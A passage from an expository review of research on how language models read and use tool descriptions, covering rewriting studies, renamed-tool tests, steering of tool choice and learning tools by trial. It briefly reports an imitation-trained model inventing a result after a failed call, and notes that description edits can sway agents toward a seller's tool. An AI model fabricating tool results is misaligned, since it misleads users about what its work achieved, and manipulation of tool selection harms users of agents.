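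Hasan and colleagues describe a typical case, a tool that fetches historical share prices. Its description lets the caller choose either a preset period, such as one month or five years, or a start and end, but it never lists the start and end as inputs or gives a date format. When a user asked what happened around last March, the description didn't explain how to request those few weeks, so the model requested several years of prices. The call worked and nothing in the result looked wrong, but it was slow and expensive. After a revised version of the server named the inputs `start_date` and `end_date` and gave the format, the model requested only the dates it needed.

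Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, measured the effect of such changes on a larger scale. They trained a small language model to rewrite descriptions. Early in training, most examples included a summary of what had gone wrong when an agent tried the tool. Later, most included only the original description and schema, so the model had to learn what a good description usually needs. At test time, it rewrote the descriptions of tools absent from its training without trying the tools first. Other methods try each tool before rewriting its description. GPT-4.1 then used the tools, once with the original descriptions and once with the new ones. A request counted as a success only if every step succeeded.

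| Test | Original descriptions | Rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, single-step requests | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| StableToolBench, multi-step requests | 33.5% | 44.6% |
| Film database (TMDB) | 49.5% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 49.3% |

The gain on the film database is large, considering that only the tool descriptions changed. On BFCLv2, a widely used test of function calling, the same rewriting raised the scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.3 to 2.4 points. The difference probably comes from how much the model has to work out. BFCLv2 offers between one and three tools per request on average, so the model has few to choose from. The film test offers 54 tools at once, and many of its requests need a result from one tool as the input to another. When Guo and colleagues added up to 150 extra tools to the StableToolBench requests, the success rate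 with the new descriptions was 61% higher, in relative terms, than with the originals.

These scores counted a step as successful if the model chose the right tool and the call ran, so a valid call with a poorly chosen value could still pass. In the main tests, Guo and colleagues also ran the correct tool before moving to the next step, whatever tool the model had chosen. This isolates the effect of each description, but it doesn't show how a real agent's mistakes would affect its later steps.

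The study also compared better descriptions with more training. A 4-billion-weight model completed 54.1% of the film and music requests. It completed 55.0% after training on tools from StableToolBench, and 62.1% with rewritten descriptions and no extra training. As with ToolLLaMA, training on one collection of tools did little to improve the model's use of another.

One example shows how a model combines a tool's description with general knowledge. The tool looks up the year a scientific work appeared, and a user asks about Newton's law of universal gravitation. With the original description, the model searched for "Law of Universal Gravitation", which is not the title of anything Newton published. The rewritten description specified that the search should use the work's full title, and the model searched for *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica*. The description didn't mention Newton,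 so the title came from the model's general knowledge.

In experiments by Hasan and colleagues, fuller tool descriptions raised success by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but they also increased the number of steps by 67% and made performance worse in one case out of six. Shorter descriptions with the right components often did just as well, though the right components varied with the model and the subject. These results are a reason not to simply write longer descriptions. Extra steps also matter more when the tool is an actuator, because each step may change something.

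An MCP server can supply general instructions on how to use its tools together, so that not all guidance has to go into every tool description. The harness may add these instructions to the model's input. The greenhouse server could use them to explain that the model should get the wind reading before changing the vents. Skills provide longer guidance, but Hasan and colleagues point out that the model still depends on the tool descriptions to fill in the inputs for each call. Kumar notes that a model connected to a complex system through MCP still has to know how that system works.

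A description can also get a tool chosen more often without helping the model use it. When Wang and colleagues compared servers that did the same job, models chose the one whose description met the researchers' standard 72% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a description could drastically increase how often models chose that tool over its rivals. A seller could use such edits to promote a poor tool. How often models choose a tool is therefore poor evidence that its description is sufficient, and a test has to check whether they can complete the task with it.

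### Plain-language calls

In *Natural Language Tools*, Johnson and colleagues (2025) removed the structured call format so that trouble with it wouldn't hide what a model understands. They gave each model a list of tools and had it write yes or no beside each one, and ordinary software read the answers. Across ten models and 6,400 trials, accuracy was 87.5% with this method, compared with 69.1% with standard structured calls.

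Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with 14 models and their own software. Each model assisted either a music venue's booking agent or a mental-health service. The model read one of 16 messages and chose which tools were needed, such as a list of upcoming events or a safety call. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the right set of tools. Models were correct 62.3% of the time when they answered in plain language and 47.4% of the time when they used structured calls.

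That average includes two models that account for 627 of the 755 outright errors from structured calls. One is Mistral 7B, which has no built-in support for structured calls, and the other is a Qwen model that failed in 307 of 320 trials. Somma and colleagues score both at zero for structured calls. Those scores are reasonable for a developer choosing a method, but they don't measure how well either model understood the tools. Plain language still leads by about 8.5 points in a simple average of the other twelve models.

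Results also vary among the twelve models. GPT-5 did about equally well both ways, scoring 81.9% in plain language and 80.3% in structured calls. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.3% in plain language and 82.1% in structured calls, although some of its data were missing. Claude Sonnet 4 did better in plain language, scoring 61.9% compared with 18.8% in structured calls. The 18.8% is so low for a model trained to make structured calls that a connection fault may have caused it, a possibility Somma and colleagues also raise. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have trained newer ones heavily on structured calls, so the advantage of plain language may have shrunk since.

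A more basic limit is that none of the tools had inputs, so the models only had to choose among them. Answering yes beside `set_vent` doesn't open a greenhouse vent, because the call also needs a zone and a percentage. Still, the experiments show that a failed structured call is weak evidence of a bad description, especially with a small model. Before rewriting a description, a tester could ask the model in plain words which tool it would use and why.

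### What a sufficient description contains

Guo and colleagues list five things a good description contains: when to use the tool and when not to, which other tools it depends on, what it returns, what values each input accepts, and how the inputs constrain one another. Few of the original descriptions in their sample of media and finance tools had any of these. The most common was what the tool returns, which appeared in 11.6% of descriptions, while only 3.3% explained when to use the tool.

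The greenhouse vents can show the difference. Here is a poor description:

```text
set_vent
Opens the vents.
zone: the zone
percent_open: the percentage
```

And here is a good one for the same tool, with a few local rules added:

```text
set_vent
Sets how far the roof vents in one zone of the greenhouse stand open.
Use it to cool a zone or make it less humid. It does not move the side windows.
Call get_wind first. Above 50 km/h, any opening over 10 is rejected.
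zone: "east" (tomatoes), "west" (cucumbers) or "nursery" (seedlings)
percent_open: whole number from 0 (shut) to 100 (fully open).
  In the nursery, the maximum is 20.
Returns the opening requested. It does not measure where the vents stopped.
```

The poor version doesn't give the name of the tomato zone, so the model might use "tomatoes", which would fail. The model could probably manage without the line about cooling, since any large model's training data covers the fact that hot air escapes through an open roof. But the grower made up the zone names, the wind limit and the rule for seedlings, so they won't be in that data. A description most needs to include these local facts, and a writer who knows the greenhouse well can easily forget to state them.

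Tool descriptions also have to be true. The rewriting model of Guo and colleagues produced a new description for Walk Score, a service that rates how walkable an address is. The original text for one input had been copied from a film database and listed the options "movie, series, episode". The new description replaced this with a rule that the format must be `json` or blank. It also limited two other inputs to the character 1 and reversed the original instruction on how to encode the address. The model produced these rules without ever calling the service. It may have learned some of them in training, since Walk Score is public, or inferred them from similar services. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes invents limits, but they didn't measure how often. The model wouldn't have seen a private tool like `set_vent` in training, so somebody who knows the equipment would have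 to check every line.

The last line of the good description matters most if a motor jams and the control program still reports the requested opening. That line gives the model a reason to check the temperature a few minutes later. A line like that adds little to a model's score in Guo and colleagues' tests, which count a step as complete once the call has run. Their rewriting model described a tool's output only 27% of the time and still produced the best results on multi-step requests.

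## Separating reading the description from recognising a familiar name

Suppose someone asks whether it will rain in Leeds tomorrow, and the model correctly calls a tool named `get_weather`, which takes one input, `city`. The model may have read the description, but it could have made the same call with the description blank, because many programs in its pretraining text contain a function with that name. A correct call to a conventionally named tool therefore doesn't show that the model learned anything from the description.

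A model that reads a tool's description can be hard to tell apart from one that recognises a familiar name until the name and the description disagree. In the cloud test by Hsieh and colleagues, a model without the documentation wrote `-P` for `--port`. A model that relies on familiar names can make the same kind of mistake even with the right documentation in its input. If the tool is an actuator, the model may move something that should be left alone according to the description.

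Testers therefore alter a tool so that a model relying on its name would behave differently from one relying on its description. The table shows five such changes to the greenhouse vent tool.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Meaningless name | `set_vent` becomes `Tool_a2fb`, with the same description |
| Paraphrased name | `set_vent` becomes `adjust_roof_opening` |
| Familiar name, forbidden use | `set_vent` now only tests the motors, and a new tool moves the vents |
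| Changed rule | `set_vent` looks the same, but 0 now means fully open |
| Reversed dependency | The model used to need a result from `get_wind` before it could call `set_vent`, and now it's the other way round |

A model that succeeds with a meaningless name didn't need the name, but a failure is harder to interpret because the description may have lacked detail. A paraphrased name is a milder test and mostly catches a model that has memorised an exact spelling. The forbidden use is the most direct test, because a model that goes by the name makes a specific wrong call that the tester can count. The last two changes test for assumptions about how tools work, which a model can carry over even when it has chosen the right tool.

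### A model trained on twelve tools

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran all five tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. They built a simulated service from public data about places in Beijing, with twelve tools for looking up details such as coordinates, phone numbers and ticket prices. They replaced the places' names with random strings such as "exotlwnk", so the model couldn't answer from memory. Each question took one to six tool calls. The 6,050 training questions and 880 test questions were drawn from separate sets of places.

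They trained one copy of the model to imitate recorded runs in which the calls were correct. They trained another by trial and reward, with 80% of the reward for a correct answer and 20% for the right format. Then they altered the tools. The table gives the percentage of the 880 test questions each model answered correctly. In every row except the first and last, the altered tool is `get_adult_cost_by_name`, which returns a discounted ticket price.

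| Test | Original model | Imitation, 200 steps | Imitation, 800 steps | Reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 29.3 | 65.6 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Paraphrased name | 30.0 | 66.6 | 78.5 | 87.7 |
| Meaningless name | 21.6 | 59.2 | 66.8 | 79.2 |
| Forbidden use | 20.6 | 21.1 | 40.8 | 64.3 |
| Changed rule | 28.0 | 72.8 | 68.9 | 92.3 |
| Reversed dependencies | 20.2 | 16.9 | 39.7 | 43.6 |

For the forbidden-use test, Lv and colleagues kept the tool's familiar name but rewrote its description to limit it to service fees, and they added a new tool, `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, for ticket prices. With unaltered tools, 200 steps of imitation training raised the model's score from 29.3% to 65.6%. On the forbidden-use test, the trained model scored 21.1%, about the same as the original model. They report the loss as a share of each model's own score with unaltered tools, which was 29.8%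 for the original model and 67.7% for the trained one. The rate of calls to the forbidden tool was 1.6% for the original model and 37.9% for the trained one.

The 200-step model scored higher with a changed rule than with no change, which suggests that its baseline score of 65.6% is unreliable. The 800-step model is a more reliable guide, and its score fell by half when the description forbade the familiar tool.

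Reward training gave better results than imitation training on every altered test. On the test that forbade a tool, the reward-trained model lost 29.6% of its score, and its rate of calls to the forbidden tool was 4.8%. When `get_adult_cost_by_name` returned an error that named a replacement, the reward-trained model answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.9% for the 800-step imitation model. In some runs, the imitation model made up a result and carried on as though the failed call had worked.

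Names and descriptions always agreed during training, so a model lost no reward by going by the name. Penalties for failed calls, which Lv and colleagues think force a model to study the descriptions, therefore can't be the whole explanation. Reward training may simply have changed the model less. Its learning rate, which scales each adjustment to the weights, was a thirtieth of the rate for imitation, and the reward-trained model lost almost exactly the same share of its score to the forbidden use as the original model did.

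A model can take in a tool's description and still not act on it, so calling the forbidden tool doesn't prove that the model ignored the description. In one failed run, the description of the distance tool said that it returned only a fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, for testing connections. The model repeated this in its reasoning, called the tool anyway and gave the fixed number as the distance between two other places. In a similar failure, the price tool had begun to return a tenth of the full price, and the model had to work out the full price from a result of 18.8. The right answer was 188. The model wrote that it was dividing by 0.1 but answered 94, which is what dividing by 0.2, the old factor for children's tickets, gives.

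Neither kind of training prepared the model for reversed dependencies between tools. In training, a place's name led to its coordinates, the coordinates led to its phone number, and the phone number led back to the name. The test reversed this order, so a name led directly to a phone number, and getting the coordinates from a name took two calls. Both trained models lost about 52% of their scores, while the original model lost 31%. The trained models often tried to follow the old order even though the documentation gave the new one. Reward training had apparently taught the model to look up what a tool does, but not to work out how the tools fit together when their order changed.

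### Repairing the damage, and how far the result extends

Lv and colleagues made the imitation model rely less on names by altering 30% of its training examples. Some of these had renamed tools and reworded descriptions. Others had an unexpected error followed by a corrected call, or a fatal error followed by a refusal to answer. After 800 steps of this mixed training, the loss on the forbidden-use test was 4.1%, compared with 50.4% after ordinary imitation. With renaming and rewording alone, it was 14.9%. The error examples alone also helped somewhat, though they changed no names, perhaps because any variety makes it harder for a model to succeed by repeating a fixed sequence.

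The researchers generated these alterations without reference to the ones in the test, so the model wasn't just practising the test. The mixed training also helped with reversed dependencies, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper gives the 800-step model's original loss on that test as 28% in its summary and 52% in its detailed results.

These numbers come from one small model, twelve tools and one kind of question. The training repeated the same twelve names thousands of times, which is close to ideal for memorising them. Large developers train on thousands of tools with varied names and descriptions, which is more like the mixed training. The original model is the closest thing here to zero-shot use, and it answered under a third of the questions correctly before anything had changed. The experiment is good evidence that narrow imitation can teach a model names in place of descriptions,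 but weak evidence about how often a current frontier model makes that mistake.

Lv and colleagues checked whether the simulation had caused these results by replacing the distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap and retraining both models. The same patterns appeared with renamed tools and with error messages. They didn't include the forbidden use or the reversed dependencies in this check.

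### When the description repeats the name

Larger models can also perform slightly or much worse when names are meaningless, depending on the tools. In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) took human-written questions about real databases and built three sets of tools for answering them. They tested agents based on GPT-4o and several open models, then replaced every function name with a placeholder such as `FUNC_0` and every input name with one such as `ARG_1`, but kept the descriptions.

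| Tool set | Tools | Questions completed, original names | With placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST-BIRD | About 1,250 specific tools, one call per question | 32–50% | 3% lower |
| SEL-BIRD | About 1,250 tools, many for a single column of data, usually several calls per question | 5–17% | Nearly zero |
| SLOT-BIRD | 7 general tools, such as filter and sort, usually several calls per question | 6–15% | Nearly zero |

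Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions, which are specific in REST-BIRD and generic in the other two sets. One REST-BIRD tool has a name beginning `get_free_meal_count_ratio`, and its description reads "Get free meal count ratio for a given county". Removing the name removes almost no information, because the description repeats it. The small loss shows that the agents could find a tool from a plain description of its job, but not that they could learn an unfamiliar operation from a manual.

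The near-total failures in SLOT-BIRD and SEL-BIRD are less informative than they look. The agents had completed at most 17% of those questions with the original names, so their scores had little room to fall. The questions also take almost three calls on average, and one wrong call can spoil the answer. An agent that makes the right call nine times in ten gets 73% of three-call questions right. If placeholders cut that to five times in ten, it gets only 12.5% of them right, but still gets half of one-call questions right. The same loss of understanding would therefore look far worse in the two harder sets. Because the experiment removed function names and input names together, it can't show which of them the agents had relied on.

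### Renamed tools and the models of 2026

Models from 2026 also make more mistakes when a tool has an unexpected name. The best evidence comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that doesn't exist, picks the wrong one or fills in invalid inputs. The study used about 1,000 requests, with six versions of the tool list for each. Every list included the correct tool and had at most ten tools.

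In one version they changed only the correct tool's name, to one that shared no significant words with the original. For example, `send_email` became `msg_dispatch` but kept the description "Send an email to a recipient". In another version they kept the name and reworded the description. In a third they added two or three tools with similar names but different functions. The table gives the percentage of requests for which each model chose a wrong or nonexistent tool.

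| Model | Original | New name | Reworded description | Similar tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9 | 19.6 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9 | 26.7 | 10.1 | 17.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6 | 25.6 | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6 | 31.4 | 14.6 | 20.3 |

Changing a tool's name raised errors roughly three to four times as much as rewording its description. For GPT-6.1 Sol, errors rose by 15.7 points with a new name and by 5.2 with a reworded description. Since rewording made some difference, the models were using the descriptions, but the name evidently mattered more. These models are also much stronger than Qwen2.5-7B and had far broader training, so the result can't be explained by a small model having memorised twelve tools.

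Some features of the test probably make the problem look worse than it would be in practice. Qi and colleagues ran the four models without their extended reasoning, which might have caught some of the mistakes. The test also scored a single call, so a model had no chance to correct itself after an error message.

The renaming was also uneven in some lists. In one example, three currency tools had names starting with `currency_conversion`, and only the correct one lost that prefix when it was renamed `fx_historical_lookup`. A model could reasonably think the two tools that kept the prefix were more likely to be correct. Real tool lists also mix naming styles, especially when they come from several providers, but renaming all three tools would better isolate the effect of the name.

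The study shows that 2026 models make more errors when a familiar name is removed. None of the six versions includes a forbidden use or reversed dependencies, so the study doesn't show how models behave when a familiar name remains but its description forbids the obvious use, which is the more dangerous case for an actuator.

Qi and colleagues also found that training models to avoid wrong tool calls can make them rely more on tool names. They tested five published methods for reducing these errors on two smaller models, and all five reduced errors with the original tools but increased them when the tools were renamed. For example, the training method behind Gorilla cut Llama 3.1 8B's error rate from 22.7% to 13.2% with the original names but raised it from 50.4% to 58.9% with new ones.

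Their own method doesn't change the model's weights. A small classifier examines the model's internal activity for signs that the tool list conflicts with what the model expects. When it finds them, the method increases the model's attention to the names and descriptions in its input. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier parts of the text when generating the next piece.) Llama 3.1 8B's error rate with renamed tools fell from 50.4% to 8.6%. The descriptions were the same in both cases, so most of the errors had come from too little attention to information already in the input, rather than from missing information.

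### Reading a tool choice inside the model

In the experiments described so far, researchers inferred what a model relied on from the calls it made. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, looked inside the model for its choice of tool, before it wrote the call. A model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. For each tool, the researchers took two or three requests that needed it, recorded the hidden state at the last token before the answer, and averaged these states to get what they call a tool vector.

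To predict which tool a new request needs, they compare its hidden state with all the tool vectors and pick the one that points in the most similar direction. To steer the model from tool *a* to tool *b*, they add a scaled difference between the two vectors to the hidden state *h*:

h → h + α(v_b − v_a)

Here v_a and v_b are the tool vectors, and α sets the strength, usually 0.7. If a user asks about rain, adding the calendar vector minus the weather vector should push the model towards writing the calendar tool's name, even though the request hasn't changed.

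Wu and colleagues tried this on eight models with 4 to 27 billion weights, using a list of 15 invented tools, which gives 15 × 14 = 210 ordered pairs of a starting tool and a target. Steering made the models write the target's full name in 56% to 78% of the pairs, depending on the model. Without steering they wrote it in at most 1%, and random changes of the same size switched no more than three pairs. Most targets didn't suit the request, so the rate measures control over the choice of tool, not the quality of the call.

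Part of the shortfall comes from the tools' names. Steering at the last layer changes only the first token the model writes, and four of the tools have names that begin with `get`. Steering therefore can't switch the model from one `get` tool to another, which rules out 12 pairs. From each of the other 11 tools, it can switch the model to at most one of the four, which rules out 33 more. Steering switched the models on 72% to 99% of the remaining 165 pairs.

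Steering at the last layer may therefore only make a certain first word more likely, which would reveal little about how the model chooses a tool. To check, Wu and colleagues removed the part of the steering direction that raises the scores of the tools' names. Steering at the last layer then caused almost no switches, but in the middle layers of the three models they studied closely, at least 92% of the switches remained. The models had apparently begun to choose a tool before choosing the words for it.

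The reading half of the method is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. A separate program that converts sentences into numbers predicted the correct tool about as well as the hidden state did, using only the user's request and without access to the tool list or the model. It could do this because the correct tool depends mostly on what the user wants. For example, a question about rain needs a weather tool. Accurate prediction may therefore require only the topic of the request, so it doesn't establish that the hidden state contains the model's choice, let alone that the model has read a description.

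Wu and colleagues tested whether a reading from the model's last layer reflects the model's choice of tool or only the request. They shuffled the order of the tools, which sometimes changed the model's answer to the same request. A predictor that sees only the request can't tell which answer goes with which order. For Gemma 3 4B, the last-layer reading matched the answer the model gave under the same order 172 times and the answer from the other order 75 times, so it contained some information about the choice itself. For Qwen 3 4B, the reading matched each answer 76 times. For Llama 3.1 8B, the split was 92 to 80, too close to meet the standard the researchers had set beforehand.

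The steering results are stronger evidence, since changing the hidden state changed the call. But they don't show whether the model relied on the name or the description, because the input normally contained both. Tool vectors transferred less well when the researchers renamed the tools, so the vectors probably contain information about the names as well as what the tools do. After a steered model wrote the new tool's name, it sometimes filled in the inputs specified in that tool's schema, and the same happened when the researchers supplied the name directly. In those cases, the name was set before the model used the details of the schema.

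### How familiar associations help and mislead

Qi and colleagues measured how strongly a model expects a particular tool before it sees any list. They removed the tools from the input, gave the model the same request ten times and counted the names it came up with. The strength of its expectation is the share of the most common one:

S = (number of times the model wrote its most common tool name) / 10

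If a model answers a request about rain with `get_weather` eight times and `weather_lookup` twice, S is 0.8. Across six open models and 300 requests, the average S ranged from 0.61 to 0.78. The models usually chose the same tool name for a given request, even though they hadn't been shown one.

The researchers then gave each model either the tool it expected or an equivalent with a different name and a reworded description. With the expected tool, Llama 3.1 8B chose wrongly about 5% of the time, whether its expectation was weak or strong. With the substitute, its error rate was 18.3% in the fifth of requests where its expectation was weakest and 79.0% in the fifth where it was strongest. Both conditions used the same requests, so the extra errors can't simply be due to harder requests. Larger models were also affected. Qwen 3.5 27B's error rate with the substitute rose from 9.5% to 60.4%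 between the same two groups, but stayed below 3% with the expected tool.

A model can infer a good deal about a tool's purpose and likely inputs from a conventional name, and this can make up for a poor description. The same knowledge hurts when the tool has been renamed. Qi and colleagues' results mean that renaming a tool for a very common job can be riskier than renaming one for an obscure job, because the model has a stronger expectation to overcome.

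Models show a similar dependence on names when they read program code, even though the names don't affect what a program does. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the meaningful names in programs and asked models to predict the output. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one collection and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. In a separate example, GPT-4o recognised a program as the game Minesweeper from its original names, but with the names obscured it only described the grid updates line by line. Le and colleagues suggest that names help a model retrieve patterns it has memorised.

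A new greenhouse controller that behaves differently therefore shouldn't inherit the name `set_vent`, even if its description is accurate. A name such as `set_roof_opening_in_notches` would give the model a correct association, but it would make a poor test of whether the model can learn from the description, because the name already contains the rule.

Giving a tool a meaningless name removes only some of the help a model gets from pretraining. To use `Tool_a2fb`, the model still has to understand words in its description, such as "roof", "open" and "cool", which it learned in pretraining.

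## Using tools whose descriptions are missing or incomplete

A model could learn something about a tool with no description and an uninformative name, such as `Tool_a2fb`, by calling it and reading the result. Hasan and colleagues found flaws in nearly every tool description they checked, so agents often have to learn about tools this way.

### Learning from a few calls

The model's weights don't change during a session, so whatever it learns about a tool has to be in its input, either in the results of its calls or in notes it has written. The model loses what it learned if that text is removed. While the text is there, the model can use it in later calls. For example, if it writes down a rule after a call, it can follow that rule just as it would follow a line of the tool's description.

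Suppose the grower's new misting unit comes with this description:

```text
set_mister
Runs the misters in one zone.
zone: the zone
duration: how long to run
```

The grower asks for two minutes of mist on the seedlings. The tool's description doesn't give the unit for `duration`, but the control program reports when each run started and stopped.

| `duration` | Result | What the model can write down |
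|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran 14:02:10 to 14:02:10 | The unit is shorter than a second. |
| 100 | Ran 14:02:30 to 14:02:40 | The unit is a tenth of a second. |
| 1100 | Ran 14:03:00 to 14:04:00 | This should have taken 110 seconds. Either there is a limit or the tank is empty. |
| 500 | Ran 14:04:20 to 14:05:10 | The tank isn't empty, so runs probably stop at 60 seconds. |

The seedlings have now had their two minutes of misting, because the model chose the last two values to make up the total. Starting with 1 was sensible because, if the unit had been minutes, a first call of 120 would have run the misters for two hours.

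The 60-second limit is less certain than the unit because only one call supports it. A drop in water pressure could have stopped that run, and the other zones may have different limits. The model also needed informative results, since it would have learned almost nothing from a bare "OK" after each call.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that deliberately follows this procedure in puzzle games with unstated rules. The agent tests each guess with a short batch of actions, then records confirmed rules, ruled-out guesses and reusable scripts in files. These files remain available even when the conversation is too long for the model's input.

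### Writing the missing description

An agent can also try out a tool before anyone needs it and use the results to improve the tool's description. In *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model calls the tool with various inputs until some calls work, then writes a question that each working call would answer. The method uses these pairs to test and improve the description, favoring questions that the model gets wrong. Afterwards the model receives the new description and some of the pairs as examples, so its use of the tool isn't strictly zero-shot, although no person wrote the examples.

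Fang and colleagues tested the effect of missing descriptions using functions from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, first with the original descriptions and then with about half of the input descriptions removed at random. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original descriptions | Half of input descriptions removed | Half removed, then PLAY2PROMPT |
|---|---|---|---|
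| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.9 | 80.8 | 86.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.8 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.0 | 77.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 92.4 | 88.7 | 91.6 |

By trying the tools, the models recovered most or all of their lost performance. The loss was small, probably because a model can guess what many inputs mean from their names. PLAY2PROMPT also helped when the descriptions were complete, raising GPT-4o to 94.9% on the same functions. On StableToolBench, whose tools are more varied, it added 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model.

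Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, removed far more information. They built three environments:

- **Everyday functions.** These come from the same leaderboard and do jobs such as fetching the weather or computing the area of a polygon. Each function's name became a label such as `function_1`. The hardest version also removed the description and the names of the inputs. One easier version kept the description, and another kept the input names.
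- **Chess.** The agent doesn't choose moves itself. On each turn it picks one of several tools that look identical and plays the move the tool suggests. One version has three tools of different strengths. Another has four tools, each of which plays well in one phase of the game and at random in the others.
- **Search.** The agent answers hard research questions with nine search tools, each covering an unstated part of a document collection.

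The ToolObserver method has the agent attempt a task with whatever descriptions exist. A second model, the editor, then rewrites the descriptions based on the record of calls and results, and the agent tries again. With the everyday functions, the agent practises on the test question, without access to the correct answer, until the editor has nothing to change, which took two to three and a half rounds on average. In chess and search, where the tools stay the same from task to task, the agent practises on separate training tasks and the editor can see how well each attempt went.

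On the hardest version of the everyday functions, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with PLAY2PROMPT. When the functions had descriptions but no input names, the models initially scored zero because they kept making calls with no inputs. ToolObserver raised the score to 86%, compared with 95% for full documentation. On the hardest version, PLAY2PROMPT used about 1.7 million tokens for exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, because it tested hundreds of tools one by one whether or not a question needed them. The ratio was as low as 3.5 on the easier versions.

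The 80% score comes from the agent's final attempt at questions it had already tried, so it shouldn't be compared with scores for first use. The descriptions behind that score also described the tools poorly. Hallinan and colleagues scored how closely descriptions matched the originals in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. GPT-5's averaged 0.44, and PLAY2PROMPT's averaged 0.51 despite a much lower task score. The editor had probably described only what one question required, which is enough for that question but might not help with the next.

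The gains in the other two environments were smaller. The table gives GPT-5's results.

| Measure | No useful description | ToolObserver | True description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess phases: picked the best tool | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Chess phases: playing strength (Elo) | 728 | 1020 | 1411 |
| Chess strengths: picked the best tool | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Chess strengths: playing strength (Elo) | 1572 | 1756 | 2341 |
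| Nine search tools: correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| Nine search tools plus a general one: correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

Picking at random among the three chess strengths would select the strongest tool a third of the time, so the agent's 29.1% is worse than chance. Hallinan and colleagues reply that a weaker tool is often good enough to win, and the agent's playing strength did improve. But the rewritten descriptions show that the editor missed the difference in strength. It recommended the weakest tool for "a decisive, forcing solution" and the strongest for defence, without mentioning that one was better. It also recommended the opening specialist for endgames, where that tool plays at random. Its descriptions of the middlegame and endgame tools were better, and pointed to roughly the right phases.

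The editor gets much less useful feedback from chess than from a function call. A wrong input name in a function call usually produces an immediate error about that input. During practice in chess, the editor saw a position after ten moves, which might have resulted from several tools and also depended on the opponent's replies. The greenhouse model would have the same trouble learning from the health of the tomatoes a week later.

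### Training a model to try tools first

A model can learn from trying a tool only if it calls that tool. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that needs a new tool called `jokes_of_the_day()`. A model trained extensively on `search()` may call that instead and give a wrong answer, even though the right tool is on its list.

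In ToolMaster, Gao and colleagues therefore trained models to test tools before relying on them. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated runs in which it called the tools to see how they behaved, then solved the problem, correcting its mistakes along the way. Smaller models learned to imitate these runs on 1,500 requests, then trained with reinforcement learning on 800 more.

With this training, the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 rose from 43.4% to 66.4% on StableToolBench. On two tests outside its training data, it rose from 69% to 86% with the film database and from 16.7% to 37.4% on ToolHop, a set of questions that need several tools in sequence. The same training without trials reached 61.5% on StableToolBench, so learning to run trials accounts for about 5 points of the 23-point improvement. The newer Qwen3-8B gained less from the full method, rising from 79% to 82% with the film database.

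Gao and colleagues also checked whether trials help more with tools unlike those in training. They sorted the ToolHop tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembled that of the training tools. On questions that needed tools from all three groups, the model trained without trials called the most familiar tools most often, while ToolMaster called tools from each group about equally often. ToolMaster's advantage was also larger on questions that needed at least one unfamiliar tool than on questions with only familiar ones. The success rate of individual calls, however, rose most for the least and the most familiar tools, and least for the middle group. These results come from one small model, but they suggest that testing tools can counteract the preference for familiar ones.

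### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a benchmark that leaves out the goal as well as the description. The benchmark is a collection of puzzle games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player takes an action, sees how the grid changes and has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the first level is easy so that players can learn the controls. At least two of ten first-time human players solved every game from start to finish.

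Players get a little information about the controls. The actions are named `ACTION1` to `ACTION7`, and each game lists the ones it allows. ARC Prize's developer page, *Actions*, loosely associates the first four with up, down, left and right. `ACTION5` may rotate, select or attach something, `ACTION6` takes a pair of coordinates, and `ACTION7` is undo. The effects vary by game. People play with arrow keys and a mouse, so they get much the same hint. ARC Prize's standard prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest covers only how to reply. A model therefore gets a schema with almost no description, though it may have learned the loose associations from the public page.

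The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a model completes a level in *a* actions, and *h* is roughly the median for first-time human players who completed it, the level's score is

S = (h / a)²

If people need 10 actions, a model that needs 100 scores 1% and one that needs 20 scores 25%. Using fewer actions than people earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Reasoning between actions isn't counted. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that completes only the first three can therefore score at most 6/15, or 40%.

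Exploratory actions count the same as actions that carry out a plan, so the score reflects how much trial and error the model needed to learn the game. A model that won by trying everything would score close to zero.

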